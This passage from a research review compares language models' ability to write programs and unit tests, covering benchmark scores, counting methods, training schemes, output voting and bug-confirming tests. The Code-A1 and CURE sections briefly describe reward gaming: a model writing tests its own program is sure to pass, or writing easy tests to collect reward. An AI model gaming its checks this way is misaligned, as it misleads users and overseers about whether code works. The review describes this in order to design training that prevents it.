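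The judge and the tests tended to fail on the same problems. On VerilogEval-v2 problems with both correct and incorrect candidates, the tests alone led to a wrong choice 38.1% of the time and the judge alone 24.8%. If these errors were unrelated, both would fail on about 9.4% of the problems, but both failed on 16.1%. Some problems are hard for both, and a vague description can cause the same error in both.

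Even so, enough of the errors differ that combining the two methods helps, and not only in Verilog. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), which deals with repairs to real software, choosing by tests and choosing by a trained judge each levelled off at 42 to 43%, while combining them reached 51%.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to decide whether a program is correct and, if it judges the program incorrect, to produce a counterexample on which the program fails. A computer can then check the counterexample, so a rejection doesn't depend on the model's judgment alone.

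But a model can get worse at judging programs while staying about as good at finding counterexamples. During 100 steps of one training run, the share of wrong programs that the model broke stayed at about 60%, while the accuracy of its verdicts fell from 74.8% to 57.8%. The model tried to break programs more often, and more of its answers were cut off because they had grown too long. In a run that limited answer length, the verdicts stayed more accurate.

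## How the unit of counting, difficulty and training change the answer

Studies disagree about whether models write better programs or better tests largely because they count tests differently. Xiong and colleagues counted single test cases and found them more reliable than programs, while Lin and colleagues counted whole test suites and found programs more reliable by two to one. Problem difficulty and the models' training also change the result.

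### One test case or a whole suite

In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 66.28% for tests and 61.70% for programs. Each test attempt had up to three assertions and could get partial credit, so an attempt with two right and one wrong counted as two thirds of a success, while a program with one mistake usually gets no credit.

Suppose a test suite also had to be entirely correct. If each assertion is right with probability *p* and the mistakes are independent, all *k* assertions in a suite are right with probability *p*^*k*. For three assertions at GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy, this gives

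0.6628³ ≈ 0.29

Counted this way, the model would write a correct suite 29% of the time and a correct program 62% of the time. About 85% of its assertions would have to be right for its suites to be correct as often as its programs.

Real mistakes are not independent, because a model that misreads a task will probably get several outputs wrong. In the extreme case, every suite would be entirely right or entirely wrong, so 66% of suites would be correct and tests would still be ahead. The true figure probably lies between 29% and 66%, so the same data could support either view.

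In Lin and colleagues' data, Llama 3.1 8B got 37.6% of its test cases right. If its mistakes were independent, at most 14% of suites with two or more test cases would be fully correct. The actual share was 18.6%, so the mistakes clustered, but many suites still contained both correct and incorrect test cases.

Strict counting halved Llama's score for tests but lowered its score for programs by only 5.6 points, because programs tend to be either wholly right or badly wrong. One bad line can make a program's output wrong on most inputs, while each expected output in a test suite is a separate answer that can be wrong even if the others are right.

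Which count matters depends on how a system uses the tests. If it rejects a program after one failed test, the whole suite has to be correct. CodeT adds up the results of hundreds of tests and can tolerate many wrong ones, so the accuracy of individual tests matters more.

### Predicting outputs for given inputs

Lin and colleagues also found the opposite result when they gave Llama 3.1 8B the input from a trusted test and asked only for the expected output, a task known as *test output prediction*. The model did slightly better at this than at writing programs, with 42.68% against 38.60% on MBPP and 20.14% against 18.23% on LiveCodeBench.

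The paper therefore has four scores for the same model on MBPP, and programs come second.

| What counts as one success | Score |
|---|---|
| A test suite in which every test case is correct | 18.6% |
| A single test case that the model wrote | 37.6% |
| A program that passes all the benchmark's tests | 38.6% |
| The correct output for one of the benchmark's inputs | 42.7% |

The last two rows measure different things. An MBPP program has to handle all three of the benchmark's inputs for its problem, while a prediction has to be right for only one. The model is also given the input for each prediction, so it can't lose points by choosing an invalid one or gain them by choosing a trivial one.

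The model scored five points lower on its own inputs than on the benchmark's, though it should have scored higher if choosing easy inputs were a large advantage. This is only weak evidence against the easy-input argument, because some of the model's tests may have failed due to invalid inputs and the two scores average the results differently.

### LiveCodeBench's paired tasks

LiveCodeBench includes tasks for writing programs and for predicting outputs. Jain and colleagues ran models from 2023 and 2024 on both, and 32 of the 33 models with a score for each did better at predicting outputs. The exception was the 33-billion-parameter OpenCodeInterpreter, which predicted fewer outputs correctly than the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

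| Model | Correct programs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (January 2024) | 22.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 32.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) | 41.1% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 68.9% |

These gaps look like strong evidence that tests are easier, but the two tasks differ in several ways:

- The programming problems come from three contest websites, while all the outputs come from one of them, LeetCode.
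- The inputs for output prediction are the examples in LeetCode's problem descriptions. Jain and colleagues chose them because people can reason through them.
- A program has to pass about 18 hidden tests on average, some of them large enough to defeat slow programs. A prediction concerns one input.
- The total score for programs is the plain average of the scores on easy, medium and hard problems. Hard problems therefore count for a third of the total, although they make up only a quarter of the problems.

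The mix of easy, medium and hard problems explains little of the gap. GPT-4o solved 88.3% of the easy problems, 33.2% of the medium and 4.2% of the hard. Of the benchmark's LeetCode problems, 18% are hard. Weighting GPT-4o's three scores by LeetCode's mix would raise its total from 41.9% to about 46%, still far below 68.9%.

The unit of counting could account for much more. The full output-prediction set has 442 inputs from 181 problems, or about 2.4 per problem. If GPT-4o's mistakes were independent, it would get every output right on 47% of problems with two inputs and 33% of problems with three. Its score for writing programs is between those figures. Because mistakes cluster, the real percentages would be higher, but Jain and colleagues do not report results per problem.

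Models that are better at solving programming problems are usually better at predicting outputs too. Across models, scores on any two LiveCodeBench tasks have a correlation above 0.88. But the ranking of models can differ between tasks. Claude 3 Opus predicted more outputs correctly than the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo (58.7% against 55.7%) but solved fewer programming problems (32.8% against 36.3%).

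### Harder problems

Jain and colleagues do not split output prediction scores by difficulty, but Han and colleagues do for Llama 3.1 8B. The closest model with programming scores split by difficulty is its predecessor, Llama 3 8B.

| Difficulty of the problem | Correct programs, Llama 3 8B | Correct outputs, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| Medium | 3.5% | 35.3% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 18.2% |

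The two scores are almost equal on easy problems. On harder ones, the programs nearly always fail, while the model still gets a fair share of the outputs right.

The comparison favours output prediction because its column comes from a newer model that also took a majority vote over ten answers. It covers only 76 predictions, so the figure for hard problems is based on very few. But the pattern matches Wang and colleagues' results on CodeForces, where tests also scored higher than programs.

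Han and colleagues argue that difficulty should describe the input instead of the problem, because a hard problem can have an easy input. They had GPT-4-Turbo write ten programs for each input and rated the input by how many of them returned the right output. Llama 3.1 8B got 35.3% of the easy inputs right, 40.9% of the medium ones and 23.7% of the hard ones. The rating is an imperfect guide to the model's accuracy, perhaps because an input that a program handles easily can still take a lot of reasoning.

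Harder problems lower the accuracy of whole test suites more than that of single tests. In Li and Yuan's experiment, which used up to five tests per problem, GPT-4's test accuracy fell from 84.63% on HumanEval to 57.95% on LeetCode-hard. If mistakes were independent, the share of five-test suites with no errors would fall from 43% to under 7%. The drop would be smaller if mistakes clustered in the same suites. On hard problems, a model can be better at writing single tests than programs and still rarely write a fully correct suite.

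### Training a model on its own agreement

Scores from a single moment can't show whether a gap between the two skills is permanent. Lin and colleagues tried to close it with a method called Sol-Ver, short for "solver-verifier", in which one model learns from its own programs and tests:

1. The model writes programming problems, taking ideas from snippets of public code. This produced 103,280 problems after the removal of duplicates.
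2. It writes several programs for each problem.
3. It writes test inputs of different kinds, then finds the expected outputs by step-by-step reasoning and majority voting.
4. Sol-Ver selects tests that run as many branches of the code as possible and have varied outputs. Otherwise, a program that always returned `True` might pass.
5. A computer runs the programs on the tests. If at least one program passes every test, Sol-Ver treats both the program and the tests as correct.
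6. The model trains on these agreeing programs and tests, so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones.
7. It then trains on pairs of good and bad answers. A program that passed is paired with one that failed, and the agreed output with a different output that the model had given for the same input. This step uses *direct preference optimization*, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.
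8. The improved model starts again from new data.

Lin and colleagues ran three rounds. In the third, a program had to pass the tests of both earlier versions of the model.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, programs | 38.60% | 40.80% | 40.80% | 41.00% |
| MBPP, outputs | 42.68% | 49.50% | 51.01% | 51.76% |
| LiveCodeBench, programs | 18.23% | 25.97% | 26.38% | 27.24% |
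| LiveCodeBench, outputs | 20.14% | 37.09% | 40.65% | 41.50% |

Output prediction improved much more than programming. On LiveCodeBench, it doubled, while the score for programs rose by about half. (The paper's abstract gives average improvements of 19.63% for code and 17.49% for tests. The second figure refers to a fall in the share of wrong programs that passed the tests, and does not include the gains in accuracy.)

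About three quarters of both gains on LiveCodeBench came from the first round of step 6. Lin and colleagues started from a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of that first-round gain probably came from learning to answer in the required format. In one of their examples, a function should return a labelled answer, such as "GCD(8, 7) = 1" for the greatest common divisor of 8 and 7. The model's test had the right number after every round, but it left out the label after the first, used "PGCD" after the second, and had the correct label only after the third.

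The tests became more accurate and somewhat stronger. Lin and colleagues collected 400 wrong programs for each benchmark and measured how often these programs passed the model's tests. The rate fell from 12.75% to 9.60% on MBPP and from 20.76% to 18.63% on LiveCodeBench.

The method depends on strict agreement between programs and tests. In the first round, only 45% of the problems had a program that passed every test. When Lin and colleagues accepted programs that passed at least one test, they had twice as many training pairs, but the model's programming score on MBPP fell to 36.00%, below its starting score. Requiring a pass rate above 75% worked about as well as requiring 100%. A program can pass every test when both contain the same mistake, so some wrong answers must have remained in the training data.

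These results suggest that training can at least partly fix a model's weakness at writing tests. They don't show that Sol-Ver closed the gap that motivated it, because Lin and colleagues did not compare programs with whole test suites again after training. Llama was already slightly better at predicting outputs than at writing programs, and training widened that difference from 2 to 14 points on LiveCodeBench.

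### Training programs and tests against each other

Sol-Ver trains on cases in which a program and its tests agree. Later methods also train on disagreements, mostly through reinforcement learning. Rewarding tests only for correctness encourages easy ones, so the reward also has to favour strong tests.

Wang and colleagues designed such a reward for CURE, the system behind the training results described earlier. CURE has the model write several programs and several tests for each problem, and runs them all. It uses trusted tests to sort the programs into correct and wrong ones, then scores each generated test as follows:

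- If every correct program passes the test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose four of ten programs are correct. A test that all four correct programs pass and five of the six wrong ones fail earns 5. A trivial test that all ten pass earns 0, as does a test that none pass. A test that one correct program fails and three wrong ones pass earns −3.

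Training with CURE on 4,500 problems raised the accuracy of single programs by 5.3% for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. When the models used their own tests to choose among several programs, accuracy rose by 9.0%. The larger second gain suggests that better tests contributed as well as better programs. Unlike UTGen, CURE needs no reference solutions, but it does need trusted tests for its training problems.

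*ZeroCoder* (2026) trains a model only on the results of running the model's own programs on its own tests. Before training begins, it removes problems that are much too easy or too hard, because every program gets similar results on them, which gives the model nothing to learn from. It also assumes that the model's tests will at first fail to tell good programs from bad ones, and gradually raises its demands on the tests.

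When one model writes both code and tests, it can also earn an easy reward by writing tests that its program is sure to pass, if it sees the program while writing them. Hiding the program prevents this but leads to generic tests that miss the program's particular faults. *Code-A1* (2026) instead rewards one model for passing tests and another for exposing faults in the first one's code, so the test writer can safely read that code. The test writer's reward also depends on whether its tests are valid, since a wrong expected output would make even a correct program fail.

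With Qwen2.5-Coder models, Code-A1 produced programs at least as good as those from models trained on human-written tests, and the tests improved considerably. UTRL also trains two models against each other, according to the survey of related work in *RM-RF* (2026).

Results from these systems and Sol-Ver suggest that the gap between programs and tests is not a fixed property of language models. But most of this evidence comes from small models, and developers of the largest models seldom publish how much test writing their training includes.

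### What is known about current models

No published comparison measures both skills on the same problems for the strongest models of 2026. For programs, the model-evaluation company Vals AI (2026) publishes LiveCodeBench scores. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 90.52%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.78% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.48%. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.44% on the same leaderboard.

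Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are already close to the maximum. It does not publish exact scores by difficulty, but describes models as nearly perfect on easy problems, good on medium ones and still weaker on hard ones.

The scores for output prediction come from much older models. Han and colleagues published them in April 2026 but used models from 2024, because LiveCodeBench had not updated that task to support newer ones. On all 442 predictions, GPT-4o was the best single model, with 73.5%. GPT-4-Turbo reached 74.2% with majority voting, and 81.1% when Han and colleagues combined its reasoning with the results of running its programs.

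Running today's models on the old task would not settle the question either, because its problems appeared between May 2023 and April 2024 and newer models may have been trained on the answers. A fair comparison would need new problems, with each model writing both a program and a test suite for every problem.

The closest current comparison combines scores from two sources. In Liang and colleagues' study, a model labelled GPT-5.6 wrote tests for contest problems, choosing the inputs itself, and 76.2% of the individual tests were correct. Vals AI lists two versions of GPT-5.6, which solved 82.60% and 85.93% of LiveCodeBench's problems. These scores put programs ahead of tests even when each test is counted separately, but the problems were different, and Liang and colleagues could not confirm which model they had used.

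Tests would have to meet a much higher standard if they were counted as whole suites. A model whose mistakes are independent would need to get about 98% of its individual tests right to write correct five-test suites as often as Claude Fable 5.1 writes correct programs.

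## Whether expected outputs should come from reasoning or from running code

If a model is better at writing programs than tests, its programs could supply the expected outputs. TestChain did this with short pieces of code, and later methods run whole programs. That leaves three main ways to fill in an expected output:

- *Direct prediction*: the model reasons from the task description and the input to the output, without running anything.
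- *Voting over general programs*: the model writes many programs for the whole task, a computer runs them all on the input, and the most common output becomes the expected output.
- *Input-specific programs*: the model sees the input and writes programs that have to be right for that input alone. Their most common output becomes the expected output.

Small models are still unreliable at predicting expected outputs directly. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compared the outputs predicted by two Qwen models with those of accepted programs, counting only inputs on which all the accepted programs agreed. Qwen3.5-9B was right 58.9% of the time on one set of tasks and 50.1% on another. The older Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was right 44.2% and 27.8% of the time.

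The largest reported advantage for running code comes from *rStar-Coder* (2025), which built training data from programming contests. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote programs for 64 problems with known solutions, and the programs' most common output was right for 96.8% of the inputs. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% were right. But GPT-4o is a different model and also had to write the inputs, so running code may explain only part of the gap.

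### One model, the same inputs

Lee, Yoon and colleagues made a fairer comparison when they tested their own method, CoTT (confidence-gated transductive test generation). Every method used Llama 3.1 8B to produce expected outputs for the same ten inputs per problem. They used the resulting tests to rank five candidate programs per problem on HumanEval-R+ and MBPP-R+, the reranking benchmarks from *Scoring Verifiers*.

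CoTT starts with general programs and switches to input-specific ones only when the general programs disagree:

1. The model writes 20 general programs, and a computer runs them on each test input *x*.
2. CoTT calculates its confidence in the most common output:

   c(x) = (number of programs that returned the most common output) / (number of outputs returned)

3. If c(x) is at least 0.8, the most common output becomes the expected output.
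4. If c(x) is lower, the model writes ten programs for that input alone, and their most common output becomes the expected output.

With 20 outputs, 16 matching ones are enough and 15 are not. CoTT never adds the two votes together.

The table shows how often the tests put the best of the five programs first. The cost covers everything the model read and wrote to make the tests for one problem, including the inputs.

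| Source of the expected outputs | HumanEval-R+ | MBPP-R+ | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, one attempt | 42.5% | 42.0% | $0.060 |
| Direct prediction, several attempts (Sol-Ver's method) | 41.1% | 42.8% | $0.080 |
| Vote over general programs (rStar-Coder's method) | 59.8% | 59.8% | $0.058 |
| Input-specific programs for every input | 63.1% | 58.5% | $0.077 |
| CoTT | 62.5% | 61.6% | $0.065 |

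Voting over programs beat direct prediction by more than 17 points on both benchmarks. Several attempts at reasoning did no better than one, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the gap. Voting also took slightly less computation, because the model writes its programs once and a computer runs them on all ten inputs, whereas in direct prediction the model has to start again for each input.

The choice of inputs probably widened the gap. Lee, Yoon and colleagues deliberately used difficult inputs, which they made by finding inputs on which trial programs disagreed and then varying them. Llama's reasoning looks weaker on these than in ordinary test writing. Its tests did better in Ficek and colleagues' study, where it chose its own inputs.

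CoTT's further gain over plain voting is much less certain. On HumanEval-R+ it is 2.7 points, or about four problems, and the comparison used only one small model. Thresholds from 0.7 to 1.0 gave nearly the same accuracy, but higher ones required more computation. At 0.8, the model wrote input-specific programs for 38% of the inputs on HumanEval-R+ and 34% on MBPP-R+.

### Two inputs, two different winners

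One MBPP task asks for the Eulerian number a(n, m), which is the number of ways to arrange the numbers from 1 to n so that exactly m of them are larger than the number just before. For n = 0 and m = 10, no such arrangement exists, so the correct output is 0.

The general program that Lee, Yoon and colleagues print uses a formula for a different quantity, the number of ways to choose m − 1 things from n + m − 1. For this input, that is 9 things from 9, so the program returns 1. The vote over general programs also gave 1.

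The input-specific program begins with a special case:

```python
if n == 0 and m > 0:
    return 0
```

This gives the right answer, although the rest of the program is wrong and would return 5 instead of 4 for a(3, 1). So a program can supply a correct expected output even when it fails as a solution.

In the other case, the task is to divide one number by another and round down, and the input is `find(10, -2)`. The general programs used `dividend // divisor` and returned −5, which is correct. The input-specific program added a minus sign, as in `a // -b`, which gives 5. Seeing the negative number seems to have led the model to handle it separately, although Python's `//` already handles negative numbers.

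All the general programs agreed on −5, so the confidence was 1 and CoTT kept their answer. This was typical. The general programs usually agreed strongly when only they were right, but agreed much less when only the input-specific programs were right.

### When most programs make the same mistake

A vote over programs cannot reveal an error that most of them share. CoTT has the same weakness, because a widely shared mistake produces high confidence. If at least 16 of the 20 general programs had used the wrong formula for the Eulerian number, CoTT would have accepted 1 as the expected output without writing any input-specific programs.

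Lee, Yoon and colleagues' threshold experiments offer a rough test of how much this matters. At a threshold of 1.0, CoTT keeps the general programs' answer only when they all agree. Writing input-specific programs for every input instead, which replaces even the unanimous answers, raised accuracy on HumanEval-R+ from 62.5% to 63.1% but lowered it on MBPP-R+ from 61.4% to 58.5%. Some unanimous answers may well have been wrong, but on MBPP-R+ replacing them all introduced more errors than it corrected.

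This experiment favors voting in one respect, because Llama wrote the programs used for voting, while GPT-4o wrote the programs that the tests ranked. When one model writes both sets, the same mistake can affect both the expected outputs and the candidate programs.

Taking a vote among more programs from the same model removes few of the errors in expected outputs. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used programs written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to vote on outputs for 500 contest problems with trusted answers. The vote was right 94.4% of the time with four programs, 94.7% with eight and 95.1% with 16.

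If mistakes were independent, the extra programs would have removed far more errors. For example, if each of 16 independent programs returned the right output 80% of the time, the most common output would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The remaining errors in the experiment must have been concentrated on the same problems or inputs.

Programs from different models might share fewer mistakes. In a separate experiment on 500 problems, a vote among four DeepSeek-R1 programs gave the right output 89.9% of the time. Replacing two of them with programs by Qwen3-235B raised this to 92.6%, which removed about a quarter of the errors. However, Wu and colleagues did not report a vote among four Qwen3 programs, so the gain could also have come from Qwen3 being better at these problems.

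Wu and colleagues also had people check 150 problems that a model had invented for training. The expected outputs chosen by vote were correct for 87.3% of them. Almost all the errors came from tasks that asked for a function without saying how to read input or print results, which left their tests with empty expected outputs. When every program prints nothing, the vote is unanimous but doesn't show what the correct output is. The researchers added a filter to remove such tests.

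Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models each wrote a program for the 164 problems of HumanEval+. On 147 problems, all four programs behaved identically on the test inputs, and 95.2% of these shared answers were correct. On the other 17, the most common answer was correct 52.9% of the time. Overall, the panel of four solved 90.9% of the problems, slightly fewer than its best member alone. Agreement made a correct answer more likely, but by these figures, about seven of the panel's 15 mistakes were unanimous.

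Voting does worse when correct programs are in the minority. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a contest problem in which a program must replace the question marks in one string so that it contains the letters of another in order. For `ab??e` and `abcde`, filling in `c` and `d` works. But the most common program failed to move on to the next letter of the target and reported that there was no solution, so voting rejected a correct program that was among the samples. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) likewise found that choosing by consensus among different models consistently failed, because the models often made the same mistakes.

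Voting on each input separately avoids part of the problem. Suppose three programs are each wrong on a different one of three inputs. On every input, the two correct programs outvote the wrong one, even though no program is right on all three. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* uses this to assemble a set of expected outputs that no single program produced.

The original *rStar-Coder* method is stricter. It runs 16 programs on at least 50 inputs and counts two programs as agreeing only if all their outputs match. It then discards the problem if fewer than 60% of the programs agree, or 40% for harder problems. It kept about 24% of almost 1.6 million invented problems. Discarding that many is acceptable when building training data, but a user who wants tests for one particular task can't discard the task.

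### Using reasoning to overrule the majority

Reasoning can also choose among the outputs that programs produce. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SYNTRA. A model writes a set of programs, and SYNTRA removes those that fail a given example. It runs the rest on the test inputs and merges programs that give the same outputs on every input, so an answer from 20 programs counts no more than an answer from one.

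SYNTRA next picks an input on which the remaining programs disagree. A model receives the different outputs, reasons about the task and selects one, which eliminates every program that returned something else. This repeats until one set of outputs is left. To save time, SYNTRA picks the input guaranteed to eliminate the most alternatives, whichever output the model selects.

The table gives the share of tasks with every output correct when GPT-4.1 did the reasoning. Playgol tasks involve text changes like those made in a spreadsheet, such as turning "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". 1D-ARC tasks involve visual patterns in a row of coloured cells. Smaller models wrote the programs, and the researchers kept only tasks that had both correct and incorrect programs.

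| Source of the outputs | Playgol | MBPP+ | 1D-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program that fits the example | 66.6% | 70.6% | 24.0% |
| Direct prediction | 85.7% | 59.7% | 41.9% |
| SYNTRA | 93.3% | 85.9% | 71.8% |

Reasoning alone did better than a random program on text and visual patterns but worse on MBPP+. Lee, Koo and colleagues suggest that the text and visual tasks depend on general knowledge and pattern recognition, while MBPP+ tasks are closer to calculation.

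The gap between the two methods also depends on whether single outputs or whole tasks are counted. On MBPP+, a random program got 88.2% of single outputs right and direct prediction got 87.2%. The 11-point gap appears only when all ten outputs for a task have to be right, because the errors in direct prediction are spread over more tasks.

SYNTRA can select a correct output that only one program produced, which voting can't do. It fails if no program produced the right output, and it needs a model that reasons well enough to choose. In Lee, Yoon and colleagues' comparison, SYNTRA with Llama 3.1 8B making the choice put the best program first 56.6% of the time on HumanEval-R+ and 51.8% on MBPP-R+, and plain voting did better on both.

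### Slow programs as reference answers

A program that supplies expected outputs doesn't have to be fast. Many contest problems are hard only because the obvious solution takes too long on large inputs. A *brute-force* program, which tries every possibility, may be easy to write and will finish quickly on small inputs.

In *ALGO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the difference by asking ChatGPT to write both kinds of program. They ignored time limits when judging correctness.

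| Benchmark | Brute-force program correct | Efficient program correct |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, 35 recent problems | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval | 70.1% | 72.5% |

The model is long out of date, but the reason for the pattern still applies. On HumanEval, the obvious solution is usually fast enough, so a brute-force version is no easier to write. On contest problems, a brute-force version is easier to write because it doesn't require finding a clever method.

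In one LeetCode problem, several mechanics divide up cars to repair, and a mechanic of rank *r* needs r × n² minutes to repair *n* cars. The program must find the shortest time in which they can repair them all. For ranks 4, 2, 3 and 1 and ten cars, there are 286 ways to divide the work. Trying them all shows that the best time is 16 minutes, with four cars for the mechanic of rank 1 and two for each of the others. A brute-force program can do this instantly, but it would take far too long with a very large number of cars.

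ALGO generates small random inputs, runs the brute-force program on them, and checks faster candidates against that program's outputs. For the mechanics problem, this check rejected a wrong candidate that assigned cars by a simple rule and accepted a correct one that searched for the shortest time.

ALGO's tests were also better for choosing programs. ChatGPT wrote 20 programs for each CodeContests problem, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of selecting one. They solved 4.4% of the problems when they used the examples in the problem description, 6.8% with tests that ChatGPT wrote directly, and 12.0% with ALGO's tests.

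*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a similar case with a newer model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not solve a problem about matching two rows of cards, some of them blank. Its brute-force program still gave the right output for every test with rows of up to ten cards.

Expected outputs from a brute-force program are not always more accurate than those from reasoning. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote fewer valid tests with a brute-force program than without one, though the tests written with it caught more wrong programs. Brute force is also practical only on small inputs, which can't reveal that a candidate is too slow.

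Some reasoning models now use this technique without being told to. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that when a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a brute-force program and compared that program's outputs with those of its faster solution. o3 learned to do this during reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, it tested random strings of up to four letters.

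OpenAI does not say how much the habit improved o3's accuracy. But a model that works this way uses both methods, because it reasons about which program to trust and then runs that program before it answers. Comparisons that allow only reasoning or only running code are therefore less informative about such models than about Llama 3.1 8B.

### Using programs to remove bad tests

Instead of filling in outputs, programs can decide which finished tests to keep. ConVerTest, the method in *Consistency Meets Verification*, works as follows:

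1. The model writes test inputs and function calls without expected outputs.
2. It completes each test several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common version.
3. Separately, the model writes a program, asks itself questions about possible mistakes, and revises the program if it finds any. It repeats this to produce several programs.
4. ConVerTest runs every program on every test and selects one program with CodeT's score.
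5. It keeps the tests that this program passes and discards the rest.

The study used two Python benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Hard has tasks that involve many software libraries, and LBPP has 161 problems written to avoid overlap with older benchmarks. The first two columns of figures show the share of tests that were valid before and after step 5, and the last shows how many of the valid tests step 5 kept.

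| Benchmark and model | Valid before | Valid after | Valid tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 86% | 95% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder 480B | 76% | 91% | 91% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma 12B | 51% | 90% | 90% |
| LBPP, GPT-5-Mini | 77% | 84% | 96% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder 480B | 73% | 88% | 93% |
| LBPP, Gemma 12B | 53% | 84% | 89% |

The filter helped Gemma, the weakest model, the most. On BigCodeBench-Hard, it cut Gemma's share of invalid tests from about half to a tenth. It weakened the tests only slightly, since coverage and the share of planted faults they caught each fell by at most two percentage points.

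Better programs helped mainly by preserving valid tests, because a faulty program fails many correct tests and ConVerTest then discards them. Without the self-questioning in step 3, the share of valid tests that ConVerTest kept fell by 2 to 12 percentage points, while the share of the final suite that was valid usually stayed about the same.

The filter can't remove a wrong test that agrees with the selected program, and 9 to 16% of the tests it kept were still invalid. Of 100 invalid tests the researchers examined by hand, 28 checked for behaviour the task didn't specify, 27 reflected a misunderstanding of the task or an unusual case, 19 called a function incorrectly, and 12 came from vague or incomplete descriptions.

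None of the categories was for calculation mistakes, though the others may include a few. Having a computer do the arithmetic would therefore fix few of the wrong tests on these benchmarks. Running a program can expose a misreading of the problem only if the program isn't based on the same misreading.

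## Whether code and tests share the same mistakes

A *shared error* is a mistake that appears in both a program and its test, so the program passes. Test accuracy doesn't show how common such errors are. Two ways of checking programs can be equally accurate but let through very different numbers of wrong programs.

### Two checkers with the same accuracy

Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 tasks. It misreads a sentence in 20 of the task descriptions, for instance by taking "below" to mean "at most", and those 20 programs are wrong. The other 80 are correct.

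Two checkers now accept or reject each program, and each is right 80% of the time. The first makes mistakes at random. The second misreads the same 20 sentences, so it accepts the 20 wrong programs and judges the rest correctly. The table also includes a third checker, which makes mistakes at random and is right 60% of the time.

| Checker | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
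|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, random mistakes | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 94% |
| 80% accurate, same misreadings | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| 60% accurate, random mistakes | 48 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 86% |

The second checker accepts every program, so it is no better than having no checker. The 60% checker is wrong twice as often but is more useful for removing wrong programs. It also rejects 32 correct ones, but a system that samples many programs per task can lose some correct programs and still have others to choose from.

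CodeT assumes that programs and tests are independent samples, which corresponds to random mistakes. Tests from the model that wrote the program probably fall somewhere between the first two rows, depending partly on whether the model can see the program when it writes the tests.

### Showing the model a faulty program

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, five prompts for the same tasks. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, excluding tasks that every model had solved. The faulty program in the prompt was a wrong answer by one of the models, picked at random, and all 11 received the same one.

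For the last column, the researchers ran the correct tests on another set of wrong programs, one per task. The figures are averages over the three benchmarks.

| What the prompt contained | Test accuracy | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Description and correct program | 73.9% | 47.4% |
| Description and faulty program | 47.1% | 38.1% |
| Correct program only | 62.3% | 35.5% |
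| Faulty program only | 47.0% | 23.3% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the gap of almost 27 points in accuracy between correct and faulty code. But someone testing a program doesn't know whether it is correct, so comparing a faulty program with no program is more practical. Accuracy is 25 points lower with a faulty program than with none, while the share of wrong programs caught is only 2.5 points lower.

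When the prompt included a wrong program, the tests caught that program 63.3% of the time, only slightly less often than when the model had seen just the description (69.0%). A suite needs only one good test to catch a wrong program, so it can lose many correct tests and still catch it. Many of these programs were also easy to catch, because the researchers had picked them at random.

Huang and colleagues then asked whether a model is more easily misled by its own code than by other models' code. They compared the accuracy of tests written alongside correct and faulty programs. The difference averaged 17.1 points with other models' programs and 8.5 with the model's own. Individual results varied widely, though. For CodeLlama on HumanEval, tests were 42 points more accurate alongside its own faulty programs than alongside its correct ones, which is hard to explain except as noise.

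A smaller drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that a model's tests share fewer errors with its code. If the model has misread the task, it may write the wrong expected output whether or not it sees the program. In that case, showing it the program has little effect on accuracy.

### Counting tests that confirm a bug

To measure copying directly, Huang and colleagues counted the tests that passed on the faulty program. When the prompt contained only that program, 34.8% passed, compared with 26.3% when it contained only the correct one. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) object that most such tests are harmless, because a faulty program usually behaves correctly on most inputs and so passes many correct tests. In their data, about 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty version also passed on the repaired one.

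A test counts as *misguided* only if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one. A test that does the opposite is *effective*, because it exposes the bug. The study used 318 faulty methods (functions that belong to a larger piece of code) from open-source Java projects, and 11 models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4.

One Java method should check whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if they are stored as different types. The faulty version returns `false` whenever the types differ. A model that saw this code wrote a test expecting `false` for two copies of "abc" with different types, so the faulty code passes the test.

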